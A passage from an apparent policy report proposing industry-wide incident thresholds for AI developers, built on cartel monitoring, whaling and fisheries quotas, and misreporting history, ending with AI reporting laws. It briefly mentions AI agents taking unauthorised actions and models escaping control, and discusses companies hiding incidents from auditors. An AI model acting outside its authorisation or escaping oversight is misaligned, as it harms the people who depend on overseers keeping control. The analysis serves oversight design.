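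A cheat is less likely to be caught making a few large deals than many small ones. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount, 100 discounts have a 63% chance of exposing the cheat, and 1,000 almost certainly will. Similarly, an AI developer could probably hide one reckless project run by a small team more easily than a lax practice known to thousands of employees.

### Green and Porter's trigger price

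Stigler's firms try to identify the cheat. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can hold together even if it never does. Their firms all sell the same product and see only its market price, which depends on their combined output and on demand. When the price falls, they cannot observe directly whether somebody sold too much or customers wanted less. They follow a rule with four steps:

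1. Each firm limits its output to an agreed amount.
2. After each period, the firms compare the market price with an agreed trigger price.
3. If the price is at or above the trigger, they continue to limit their output.
4. If it is below, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in that time, and then start again.

A firm that produces too much earns more today but makes a price war more likely. For firms that care as much about future profits as about present ones, the condition for staying honest is

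g ≤ (q′ − q) × L, where L = k × (G − N) / (1 + kq)

Here g is the extra profit from cheating for one period, q is the chance of a price war if the firm is honest, and q′ is the chance if it cheats. L is the firm's loss from a price war, which depends on the length of the war, k, and on the difference between the profit per period under cooperation, G, and under competition, N. Firms that care less about the future have a smaller L and are harder to deter.

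In an example by Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week of cooperation, and a price war lasts ten weeks. If a firm earns 10 a week under cooperation and 6 in a price war, L is 10 × 4 / 1.25, or 32. If cheating for a week earned the firm an extra 2 but raised the chance of a price war to 10%, the expected cost would be 0.075 × 32, or 2.4, and the firm would stay honest. If cheating raised the chance only to 5%, the expected cost would be 0.8, and the firm would cheat.

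When the condition holds, no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out. The firms therefore know that a low price came from weak demand, but they still have to start the price war. If they didn't, a low price would no longer lead to any loss, so L would be zero and each firm would gain 2 by cheating the next week. The price war serves to make cheating unprofitable in all the other weeks, since there was no cheating to punish in this one.

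This deterrence is expensive. Cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average and a price war lasts ten, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. Their profit averages 9.2 a week, which is less than the 10 they earn while cooperating but well above the 6 they would earn without a cartel. Like Segerson's charge on polluters, the penalty falls on the whole group because nobody can see who is responsible.

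*Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) showed that even the best choice of trigger and punishment does not generally hold a cartel's output down to the most profitable level. Firms restrain output less as demand becomes more erratic or as more firms join, and with very many firms the restraint disappears.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The standard test case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It operated legally from 1880 to 1886 and set an official rate and a market share for each railroad. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether the cartel had switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in demand could explain all the movements in price. He rejected the explanation based on demand alone.

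Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated his analysis on 328 weeks of data. The method fits two equations together. The first models the tonnage shipped as depending on the rate and on whether the Great Lakes were open to competing ships. The second models the rate as depending on the tonnage, the season, which railroads were operating and whether the cartel was cooperating that week. The cooperation term measures how much cooperation raised the rate at a given tonnage. The table gives this effect as a percentage for three ways of deciding which weeks were cooperative.

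| Evidence of cooperation | Cooperative weeks | Rate compared with a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the press at the time | 203 | 44% higher |
| Porter's method, which infers it from the data | 246 | 87% higher |
| A Senate report of 1893 | 251 | 52% higher |

All three show a large effect. The second figure may be too high, because a method that infers price wars partly from low prices will find low prices during them. The sources also differ on when the cartel was cooperating, even with more than a century of hindsight. In 1881, it cooperated for 15 weeks according to the press reports and 26 according to Porter's method.

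Price wars alone do not confirm the theory, since they could also have been real breakdowns caused by cheating. Ellison (1994) therefore tested whether they followed unusual market shares, such as a sudden gain by one railroad, and found little sign of it. Unexpected changes in demand explained them better. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result using errors in the market's forecasts of New York grain prices. These results fit a cartel that punishes low demand even when nobody has cheated, although Ellison claimed only "some support" for the theory.

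*The JEC Revisited* offers another explanation. The railroads had large debts, and firms under pressure to repay them may value quick profits over future cooperation. A cartel of express delivery companies from the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns. Two cartels are too few to show that debt made the difference, but it could also explain why a drop in demand was enough to start a price war.

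### How long cartels last and why they end

Cheating ends cartels less often than Stigler's argument suggests. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and put the average life of a cartel at about five years, though many collapse within a year, others last five to ten years, and some last decades. Cartels failed most often because of new competitors or disputes over how to adapt the agreement when conditions changed. Many price wars were part of such disputes. The samples are not random, because researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught or that operated legally.

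*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a later study of 81 international cartels convicted in the US or Europe since 1990, compared ways of keeping members in line. A third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". Retaliation need not be the cause of the breakups, since a failing cartel will have more cheating to punish.

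The same doubt applies to compensation, because fragile cartels may need it most. Zhou's preliminary study of 135 cartels uncovered by the European Commission, *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* (2012), at first found no significant link between how long a cartel lasted and whether it used a system of sales reports and compensation. Zhou then compared cartels by how many national languages their members spoke, assuming that language barriers make such a system harder to run for reasons unrelated to the cartel's fragility. On this basis, the system made a break-up more than seven times less likely. The estimate depends on that assumption, and a shared language could also help a cartel in other ways, such as by building trust.

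Impatience matters too, as the formula for L implies. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartel members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. An AI developer that is running out of money, or that expects the next few months to decide the race, would likewise have little to lose if an agreement collapsed.

### Reported sales, audits and compensation

According to Zhou, 79% of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample exchanged sales figures to detect cheating. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe how this worked in two markets where neither prices nor individual firms' sales were public.

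The five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran a worldwide cartel in the early 1990s. Each had a quota, from 73,500 tons for the Japanese company Ajinomoto in 1992 down to 6,000 for the Korean company Cheil. Every month, the companies sent their sales figures to an Ajinomoto executive, who compiled a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

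Some of the cartel's members lied. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which compiled the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. One internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Even so, the cartel largely succeeded until it ended in 1995.

The citric acid cartel of the same years worked similarly. Its five members reported monthly to an executive at one of them, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. At a meeting in November 1991, the cartel decided that one member had to buy 7,000 tons from another. Output stayed very close to the plan. However, Hoffmann-La Roche added its own figure only after seeing everyone else's, which would have made it easier to submit a convenient number.

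The idea dates back at least to the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why such payments can work. Suppose each of five firms must pay $8 for every ton it reports selling, and the other four split the money equally. If firm A takes a one-ton sale from a rival, it pays $8 and loses the $2 it would have received from that rival's payment. The sale costs A an extra $10, which removes much of the temptation to undercut the others.

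But A can save the $8 by not reporting the sale. The cartel counters this by making its own collapse more likely when the total of all reports is low. The condition for an honest report is

(rise in the chance of collapse) × (A's loss from a collapse) ≥ payment avoided

If each missing ton raises the chance of collapse by one in a million, and a collapse would cost A $10 million, hiding a ton costs A $10 on average but saves only $8. As in Green and Porter's model, honest firms will sometimes suffer, because weak demand can also lower the total.

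The threat of collapse has to be tied to a low total because a firm can show invoices for the sales it reports but cannot prove that there were no others. The scheme also needs fairly steady demand, or the firms could not recognise a suspiciously low total. In one version of the model, where demand is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, the top of the range must be less than three times the bottom for three firms, and less than 1.67 times for five. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider this realistic for many of the commodities that cartels have sold. They acknowledge that the records rarely show members discussing what would make the cartel collapse, so this part of the explanation is an assumption.

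### AC-Treuhand and OPEC's outside estimates

A member that handles the figures may abuse that role, as Ajinomoto did. Some European cartels instead used AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich. From 1993, it worked for producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics. It collected their sales figures, helped to check them and calculated how far each producer had deviated from its quota. It also kept the cartel's documents in its safe and reimbursed travel expenses, so that the meetings left fewer traces in the members' accounts.

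The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand a token €1,000 for this in 2003, and €348,000 in 2009 for doing similar work for makers of heat stabilisers, which are also used in plastics. The consultancy argued that it could not restrict competition in markets where it sold nothing, but the EU's highest court rejected this argument in 2015. AC-Treuhand had no quota to protect, so it was a more neutral bookkeeper than a member would have been. But the members paid its fees, and it could check only the records they showed it.

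The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) goes further and measures its members' output without relying on their own figures. To judge whether countries have kept to their production targets, it averages estimates from several outside organisations, such as trade publications and data firms, which can draw on tanker movements, shipping records and industry contacts. OPEC publishes these estimates in its monthly report next to the figures the countries supply.

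Members still argue over the estimates. In 2016, when OPEC was preparing to cut production from existing levels, Iraq complained that the outside figures for its output were too low. A higher starting point would have allowed it to produce more. AI developers would have the same reason to exaggerate their incident counts until an agreement's baseline was set, and to understate them afterwards. Members can also disagree about whose estimates to use. In 2022, OPEC and its allies stopped using figures from the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries had founded.

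Good estimates also do not make anyone comply. Iraq and Kazakhstan repeatedly exceeded their production targets, and in 2024 both submitted plans to make up for the excess by producing less later. OPEC knew who was overproducing and roughly by how much, but it had no court that could make them stop.

### From tons of lysine to AI risk

AI developers could copy OPEC's method for the parts of their work that leave public traces, such as chip purchases and released models, but risk leaves no such trace. An AI agent's unauthorised action inside a company may have no outside witness, whereas a buyer can confirm a purchase of lysine. Even an honest count of unauthorised actions measures risk only indirectly, while a cartel can count the tons sold, which are what it wants to limit.

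In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model of the sales-reporting schemes, a low total threatens the whole cartel, which discourages members from hiding sales. A simple tripwire has the opposite effect. Under a limit of 40 incidents, a low total lets everyone carry on, so every company benefits when any of them hides an incident. The developers could add a lower limit, so that an implausibly small total would lead to an audit of all five. An audit would be better than a pause because the low total may mean that the companies have become safer.

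A lower limit would work only if the developers knew roughly how many incidents to expect. In the earlier example with an average of 10 incidents a month, chance alone would put the total between 5 and 16 in about 94% of months. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, while the model allows a ratio of only 1.67 for five firms. The developers would have to count over longer periods or find independent evidence, such as the number of agents in use and the incident rate in a sample that outsiders had inspected.

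Green and Porter's logic applies to AI in one respect. If the companies cancelled every pause that seemed undeserved, the threat of a pause would no longer discourage carelessness. Random variation in the total already weakens that threat, as in the earlier example of the alarm set at 18 incidents.

A pause is also harder to enforce than a price war. Firms join a price war without being forced, because each does best by competing once the others do, whereas each developer does best by breaking a pause. Developers could threaten to all resume work if anyone breaks the pause, which is the closest equivalent to a price war, but carrying out that threat would restart the race just after a warning about the whole industry. A pause therefore needs a penalty from outside the group, which the cartels in these studies mostly lacked.

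Compensation might be easier to adopt from cartels. A developer with an unusually high number of incidents could have to accept extra weeks of restraint after a pause, much as an oil producer makes up for excess output by later producing less. This would reduce the burden on careful companies from their rivals' mistakes. But it would require separate figures for each company, and the worst performers would have the strongest reason to lie. It also wouldn't work for an irreversible catastrophe, which later restraint can't offset.

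Finally, modern cartels had to hide from the law, while a safety agreement could operate openly if competition law allows it. The developers could publish its terms, give auditors a legal right to inspect records and protect employees who report violations. Cartels once had some of these advantages. Connor (2011), in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, writes that before price-fixing became illegal nearly everywhere, some cartels published their contracts and could enforce them in national courts. Most of these cartels still ended for reasons such as war or disputes over market shares. The railroad cartel was also legal, and on Porter's estimates it spent a quarter of its weeks in price wars.

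## Shared limits in fishing and whaling

Unlike the cartels of the 1990s, fishing and whaling fleets have shared limits openly, often under a treaty or statute. Many of these limits are common-pool quotas, which cap the combined catch without dividing it among the fleets, so every fleet must stop when the total reaches the limit. Antarctic whaling after the Second World War is the closest precedent for a collective tripwire, because regulators had to add up reports from rival countries whose ships they could not inspect.

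### One limit for the whole Antarctic

Fifteen countries signed a whaling convention in December 1946 and set up the International Whaling Commission to run it. Each season, the Commission set one shared limit for all the factory ships in the Antarctic. These ships processed whales harpooned by smaller boats called catchers. The Commission counted the catch in blue whale units, based roughly on how much oil each species yielded. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

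The International Whaling Commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) sets out the procedure:

1. Within two days of the end of each week, every government reported its fleet's catch to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway.
2. Once the total reached about 90% of the limit, the reports became daily.
3. The Bureau worked out when the fleets would reach the limit and gave every ship at least four days' notice of the closing date.
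4. After midnight on that date, no factory ship's catchers could legally kill any of these whales, however few its own fleet had taken.

In the 1957–58 season, for example, the catch had reached 13,707 of the permitted 14,500 units by 11 March, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics XLII* (1959). The next day, the Bureau told the ships to stop on 16 March. At about 217 units a day, they were on course to pass the limit on 15 March, and they finished 2.4% over it. An earlier protocol (UK Foreign Office, 1946) had required two weeks' notice. At the pace of March 1958, the fleets would have taken about 3,000 units in that time, a fifth of the limit. If companies reported AI incidents only once a quarter, a certifier would also risk acting too late, unless reports became more frequent near the threshold.

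Over eleven seasons, the Commission allowed 171,000 units and the fleets reported 170,975. But the total didn't show that the mix of species was changing. Between 1947–48 and 1957–58, the factory fleets' catch of blue whales fell from 6,862 to 1,684, while their catch of fin whales rose from 18,999 to 25,222. Part of the fall came from a shorter season for blue whales, but the species was also badly depleted, and whalers could make up the missing units with fin whales. A weighted count of AI incidents could fail in the same way. If six minor incidents count as much as one grave one, the total can stay level while grave incidents increase and minor ones decrease.

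### The race for whales

No ship had its own share of the catch limit, so any whale it left for later might go to a rival. Companies therefore bought more catcher boats with stronger engines, and the fleets reached the limit sooner.

| Season | Limit in units | Catchers | Average horsepower | Days until closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–47 | 16,000 | 129 | 1,233 | 121 |
| 1950–51 | 16,000 | 239 | 1,705 | 78 |
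| 1955–56 | 15,000 | 257 | 1,945 | 58 |
| 1956–57 | 14,500 | 225 | 2,073 | 69 |
| 1957–58 | 14,500 | 237 | 2,190 | 69 |

The companies tried to slow the race themselves. In 1953, Norwegian, British, Japanese and Dutch companies agreed to use fewer catchers. They failed to renew the agreement for 1955–56, which became the shortest season of all. New agreements for the next two seasons held most large expeditions to 12 catchers, and the season grew by 11 days even though the whale catch limit was lower. But the catchers' engines kept getting more powerful, and the Soviet company, which had not joined, went from 18 catchers to 24. AI companies that agreed to limit only their number of chips could go on competing through better algorithms.

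Dividing the limit into national shares would have removed the reason to hurry, but the convention prohibited it. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt traces the prohibition to the United States, which rejected such shares on principle and used an agreement on Pacific halibut as its model. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, add that the prohibition was meant to stop established whaling countries from monopolising the whales.

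Five countries began negotiating shares of the catch limit outside the Commission in 1958. They reached an agreement in 1962, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1964). Japan got 33%, Norway 32%, the Soviet Union 20%, Britain 9% and the Netherlands 6%. The talks stalled at one point because the Dutch wanted 90 extra units and the others offered 80. The Dutch share came to 900 units of a 15,000-unit limit, but the Dutch fleet caught only 615 units in the season before the agreement and 457 in the season after it. During the dispute, Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left the convention, and countries set their own limits, which together exceeded the old one.

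### Limits above the scientific advice

Holt writes that three senior scientists, from Britain, Norway and the United States, chose the original limit of 16,000 units during the war without knowing how many whales there were. They noted that it would cut the catch to half its 1937–38 level, and assumed that whale numbers had recovered somewhat during the fighting. The governments thought it more important to establish the principle of a total limit than to get the number right, and hoped to lower the limit later.

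Lowering the limit proved very hard. In 1954, the Commission's scientists recommended 14,500 units, but its members would not agree to cut even 500 from the existing 15,500. Uncertainty about whale numbers gave them a reason to wait, and Dutch scientists in particular disputed every sign of decline. Any country could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. When the Commission set a limit of 14,500 units for 1958–59, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union all objected, which exempted every country that had owned a factory ship in the Antarctic the season before.

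The Commission finally cut the limit deeply after three independent experts had assessed the stocks. By 1965–66 it was down to 4,500 units, but the large whales were already scarce. AI developers might also adopt a provisional threshold just to get an agreement started. The whaling record suggests that they should include a schedule for lowering it in the first agreement, since members who profit from a loose limit can block every later change.

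### Soviet whaling and the secret records

The system depended on honest reports, but Soviet reports were false from 1948 on. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales worldwide and did not report 178,726 of them to the Commission. The table shows Ivashchenko and Clapham's figures for the Antarctic.

| Species | Reported | Actually killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
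| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed, perhaps so that its reported catch would match the oil and meat its ships brought home. If so, an auditor who compared the products with the reported catch might have found nothing wrong.

Soviet whalers worked to production targets from Moscow. Crews who met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at the level the crews had just reached. Inspectors aboard one fleet wrote in 1966 that 73% of its catch broke the rules and that some of its catchers had still missed their targets. The national shares of 1962 did not restrain the Soviet fleets, which took about 34% of the Antarctic catch in 1962–63 against their agreed share of 20%.

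False figures also led the Commission to make bad rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males and lowered the minimum size to shift hunting towards females, which were already severely depleted.

There were many warning signs. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed within a few years, after two Soviet fleets had killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons. Soviet ships returned two metal tags that scientists had put in humpbacks, claiming they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. The three experts found the Soviet data so inconsistent that they left most of it out of their analysis. But the convention gave countries no procedure for reporting one another's violations, and Norway kept quiet because it feared the Soviet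 Union would withdraw.

The true catches became known only after the Cold War. In 1993, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, the Russian presidential adviser Alexei Yablokov told an American biologist that the Soviet Union had underreported its catches. Former Soviet biologists then helped to reconstruct the true figures. According to the introduction to a memoir by one of them, Alfred Berzin, some had kept the original data at considerable personal risk. Officials who had promoted the illegal whaling destroyed much of the rest. Researchers later found secret industry reports in Russian archives. The fleets had kept accurate records for their own use all along, so anyone with the right to see those records could have found the underreporting.

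### Total allowable catches

Fisheries regulators use the same kind of shared threshold, called the total allowable catch. Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock from surveys and past catches, then work out what share of it boats can take each year without depleting it. If they estimate that a stock weighs 200,000 tonnes and can sustain a harvest of 20%, the limit is 40,000 tonnes. But if the stock actually weighs 160,000 tonnes, that limit allows boats to take 25% of it. During the season, managers add up the reported landings, project when the fleet will reach the limit and close the fishery on that date.

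Politicians often set catch limits higher than scientists advise. In the European Union, scientists advise on each stock, and national fisheries ministers then negotiate the limits. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) found that ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice between 2001 and 2015, by roughly 20% on average. A higher limit benefits each minister's own fishers now, while all the countries share the losses from a smaller stock later. A government with a leading AI company would face similar pressure when voting on a threshold.

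Pacific halibut boats raced each other for the catch even under a sound limit, and the fishing seasons became very short. Canada and the United States have managed the stock together since 1923. Off British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. On the main grounds off Alaska, it shrank to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each. Boats went out in dangerous weather, crews abandoned gear they had no time to haul in, and most of the catch had to be frozen because it all arrived at once.

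Canada gave each boat its own quota in 1991, and Alaska followed in 1995. The total limit stayed in place, but a boat could now catch its share at any time in the season, which grew to about eight months. Fishers could wait out storms and sell fresh fish at better prices. But the change also led owners to buy up one another's quotas, the fleet shrank, and many crew members lost their jobs.

### Catch shares and the collapse of fisheries

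Catch shares divide a total catch limit among boats, companies or communities. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) tested whether catch shares protect fish as well as profits. They used catch records from 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 and identified 121 that had adopted individual quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest catch up to then.

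By 2003, fisheries with individual quotas were about half as likely to be in collapse as the rest. Since governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for the reform, Costello, Gaines and Lynham also compared fisheries of similar species or in the same region. In these comparisons, the collapse rate was about seven percentage points lower under individual quotas, and the gap grew by roughly half a point with each further year. This was enough to offset the general trend, which raised the rate elsewhere by about half a point a year. They calculated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, 9% would have been in collapse by 2003, compared with the actual figure of about 27%.

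The study's measure of collapse is weak because a catch can also fall when regulators protect a stock or when demand drops. A more important problem is that the comparison group included many fisheries with no catch limit at all, so the study combines the effect of having a limit with the effect of dividing it. Costello, Lynham and colleagues acknowledged in a 2010 follow-up, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, that later research had both supported and challenged their findings.

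Michael Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of a catch limit from the effect of dividing it into shares in *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?*, a study of 345 fish stocks. Overfishing occurred in 41% of stocks where regulators limited only effort (such as days at sea), 13% of those with an undivided catch limit, and 9% of those with catch shares. Shares made catches follow the limit more steadily, but neither kind of limit had a clear effect on the amount of fish in the sea. Most of the reduction in overfishing seems to come from limiting the total catch, while dividing it mainly ends the race to fish. An AI threshold could therefore be worth having even if companies never agreed on how to divide it.

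### How one boat's bycatch closes a fishery

Trawlers fishing for yellowfin sole in the Bering Sea also catch halibut by accident, and the law forbids them to keep this unwanted catch, known as bycatch. Regulators set one limit for the target fish and another for the bycatch, and the whole fleet has to stop when it reaches either. This is very close to a collective tripwire, since bycatch, like an AI incident, is a harmful side effect of profitable work.

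In an invented example, five boats share a bycatch limit of 100 tonnes. Each day, a boat catches 10 tonnes of sole and 0.2 tonnes of halibut if it fishes carefully, or 15 tonnes of sole and 0.6 tonnes of halibut if it fishes fast.

| What the boats do | Length of season | Sole for a careful boat | Sole for a fast boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are careful | 100 days | 1,000 tonnes | – |
| One is fast, four are careful | 71 days | 714 tonnes | 1,071 tonnes |
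| Four are fast, one is careful | 38 days | 385 tonnes | 577 tonnes |
| All five are fast | 33 days | – | 500 tonnes |

Each boat catches more sole by fishing fast, whatever the others do, but when all five fish fast, each catches half of what it could have. With only two boats and a limit of 40 tonnes, neither would have a reason to speed up first, because doing so would cut the season from 100 days to 50 and that boat's own catch from 1,000 tonnes to 750.

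Abbott and Wilen (2006), in *Strategic Joint Production Under Common-Pool Output Quotas*, analysed this problem for any number of boats. In their model, N identical boats each choose a daily catch h of the target fish. Bycatch rises faster than the catch:

bycatch per day = b × h^α, with α greater than 1

The season lasts until the first of three events:

T = min(target limit / fleet's daily catch, bycatch limit / fleet's daily bycatch, longest legal season)

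Suppose the bycatch limit is what will close the fishery. If the whole fleet fishes 1% faster, the season shrinks by about α%. Daily profit rises by at most 1%, so the fleet always loses. But if only one of N boats fishes 1% faster, the season shrinks by about α/N%. With α at 2 and five boats, that is 0.4%, so the boat gains whenever its daily profit rises by more than that. The fleet does best by fishing just slowly enough for the season to last as long as the law allows, but each boat has less reason to do this as the number of boats grows.

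Abbott and Wilen then gave the model values that favoured the shared limit: gear that caught fairly little bycatch, a generous bycatch limit, and high costs for sorting and discarding unwanted fish. Even so, a fleet of five boats used up the bycatch limit before the target limit, and in a fleet of twelve, every boat fished at full speed. The fleet size at which the problem starts depends on these values, but it clearly does not have to be large.

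Cleaner gear shortened the fishing season in many of the cases that Abbott and Wilen tried. It reduces the bycatch from each tonne of fish, but that also reduces the drawback of fishing fast, so boats speed up. AI developers could respond to better safeguards in the same way, by running more agents until the industry's incident count returned to its previous level.

One remedy is to charge boats for each unit of bycatch. When the target limit is the one that should close the season, the smallest charge that makes boats behave as the fleet would wish is

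charge = p(N − 1) / (b(αN − 1)) × (N × longest season / target limit)^(α − 1) − c

where p is the price of the target fish and c is what a boat already pays to discard a unit of bycatch. The charge rises with the price of fish and the number of boats. Like the taxes on total pollution described earlier, it makes each member of the group face the cost it imposes on the others. Abbott and Wilen note that pressure from other captains could in principle replace the charge, and so could a cooperative that gave each boat its own share of both limits.

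The real fishery looked much like the model. Boats used up the halibut limit in nine of the twelve years that Abbott and Wilen examined, usually with plenty of sole left to catch. In several of those years, they went well past the limit before regulators could react. The published version, *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas* (Abbott and Wilen, 2009), describes this type of shared limit as one of the most common ways to control bycatch.

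Captains tried to solve the problem voluntarily. They shared information about areas with a lot of halibut, published the names of boats with high bycatch and made some of the worst offenders sit out part of the season. But information alone does not change what a boat gains from fishing fast. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* warns that such cooperation can break down when boats do not have to comply, particularly if a shared limit can close the fishery, and recommends giving bycatch quotas to individuals or cooperatives.

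Most of the Bering Sea flatfish fleet moved to a cooperative with its own quotas in 2008. Joshua Abbott, Alan Haynie and Matthew Reimer (2015) found in *Hidden Flexibility* that the fleet's bycatch then fell substantially, mainly because captains chose different grounds and fished less at night, both of which they could have done before. AI companies may likewise overlook easy ways to prevent incidents until an incident has direct consequences for them.

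### Misreporting, observers and cameras

A catch limit works only if someone counts the catch. Daniel Pauly and Dirk Zeller (2016) led a project to estimate what countries had actually caught, using sources such as household surveys, export records and local studies. Their total for 1950 to 2010 was 53% higher than the official one. Much of the gap came from small-scale fishing that governments had never counted and from discarded fish, which the official figures exclude by design, so the gap does not measure dishonesty. The reconstructed catches also fell about three times as fast after 1996 as the official ones. The estimates are uncertain, and the United Nations agency that compiles the official figures has disputed the methods.

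Inspectors were responsible for counting the catch on whaling ships. Every factory ship had to carry at least two, but their own government chose and paid them. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011) reports that Soviet inspectors mostly helped crews meet their targets and routinely ignored illegal catches.

In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed international observers to monitor whaling. The scheme took about 17 years to start because the Soviet Union refused to discuss it, first until all whaling countries had rejoined the convention, then until they had settled their shares of the catch, and then until they had renegotiated them. It also wanted only observers from communist countries. One of its secret reports shows why it resisted, estimating that illegal whales made up 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch and that the country would lose them all under international inspection.

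When observers finally came aboard in 1972, the large illegal catches stopped. Some smaller ones continued, because the Soviet Union and Japan supplied the observers for each other's ships. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Japanese observers knew of at least some of the violations, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Rival AI companies that inspected each other could have similar reasons to be lenient.

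Observers can also change the fishing they are there to measure. In a study of Canadian fisheries, Hugues Benoît and Jacques Allard (2009) found signs that some crews fished differently with an observer aboard, which makes it risky to apply the results to boats that carried none. Cameras that run on every trip avoid this problem. New Zealand's government reported in 2024 that after it fitted cameras to the first 127 boats, their crews reported nearly seven times as many dolphin captures and 3.5 times as many encounters with albatrosses as before. The crews were probably reporting more of their dolphin captures, not catching more dolphins. Outside review of AI agents' activity logs could similarly raise the count of reported incidents even if no more were occurring.

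### Dividing a limit on AI risk

Dividing the limit into shares would fix two faults of the pooled rule, which stops careful developers along with the others and rewards rushing to use up a common allowance. In the opening example, reports of 9, 4, 12, 7 and 11 incidents exceeded the limit of 40 and stopped all five developers. With equal shares of eight, only A, C and E would be over. If developers could trade, B and D could sell their unused allowance of five incidents, leaving A, C and E with a combined excess of three. Careful developers would then earn money from their safeguards.

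Small shares are more likely than a pooled limit to be exceeded by chance. At an average of 30 incidents a quarter, the total rarely exceeds 40 by chance. But if each of five companies averages six and incidents are independent, at least one company exceeds eight in about 56% of quarters. Trading, or letting companies carry unused allowances forward, would reduce this problem. Shares also give companies more reason to hide incidents. Under a pooled limit, hiding an incident helps only if it keeps the total below the threshold, whereas with tradable shares it always saves the price of an allowance. *Cap-and-trade Bycatch Management with Costly Avoidance and Stock Uncertainty* (2015) finds that tradable bycatch quotas can achieve the best result only if regulators can observe the bycatch.

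The first allocation of shares would be contentious. Fishery managers usually allocate shares according to past catches, which for AI would reward the companies with the most incidents. Equal shares would favour small developers, and shares based on the number of agents in use would favour large ones. A newcomer would also need an allowance, which would either shrink everyone else's or raise the total.

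Some indicators cannot be divided among companies. A limit on the highest capability score applies to whichever model scores highest, so five companies cannot each be given a fifth of it. A limit on the probability of catastrophe could be divided in theory, since five independent risks of 0.4% a month add up to about 2%. But no company could show that its risk was 0.4% rather than 4%, and a company that bought extra allowances would be paying its rivals to let it increase the risk it imposes on everyone.

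Shares are therefore feasible for things that outsiders can count for each company, such as moderately serious incidents or computing power spent on capability research. Developers should still keep an industry-wide limit as well as the shares, because it would take effect even if the shares were too generous or a new company arrived without one. Thresholds for capability and catastrophic risk have to remain industry-wide.

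## Getting true reports from AI companies

AI companies already report accidents and risks through several channels, but as of December 2026 none of these produces a running total that could trigger a collective tripwire.

| Channel | Who receives the reports | Deadline after an incident | Maximum penalty | Combined figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
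| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yearly report |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None required |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | None | None | None published |
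| Frontier Risk Report | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | None | None | Joint written assessment without a count |

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. There are four types:

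1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
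3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
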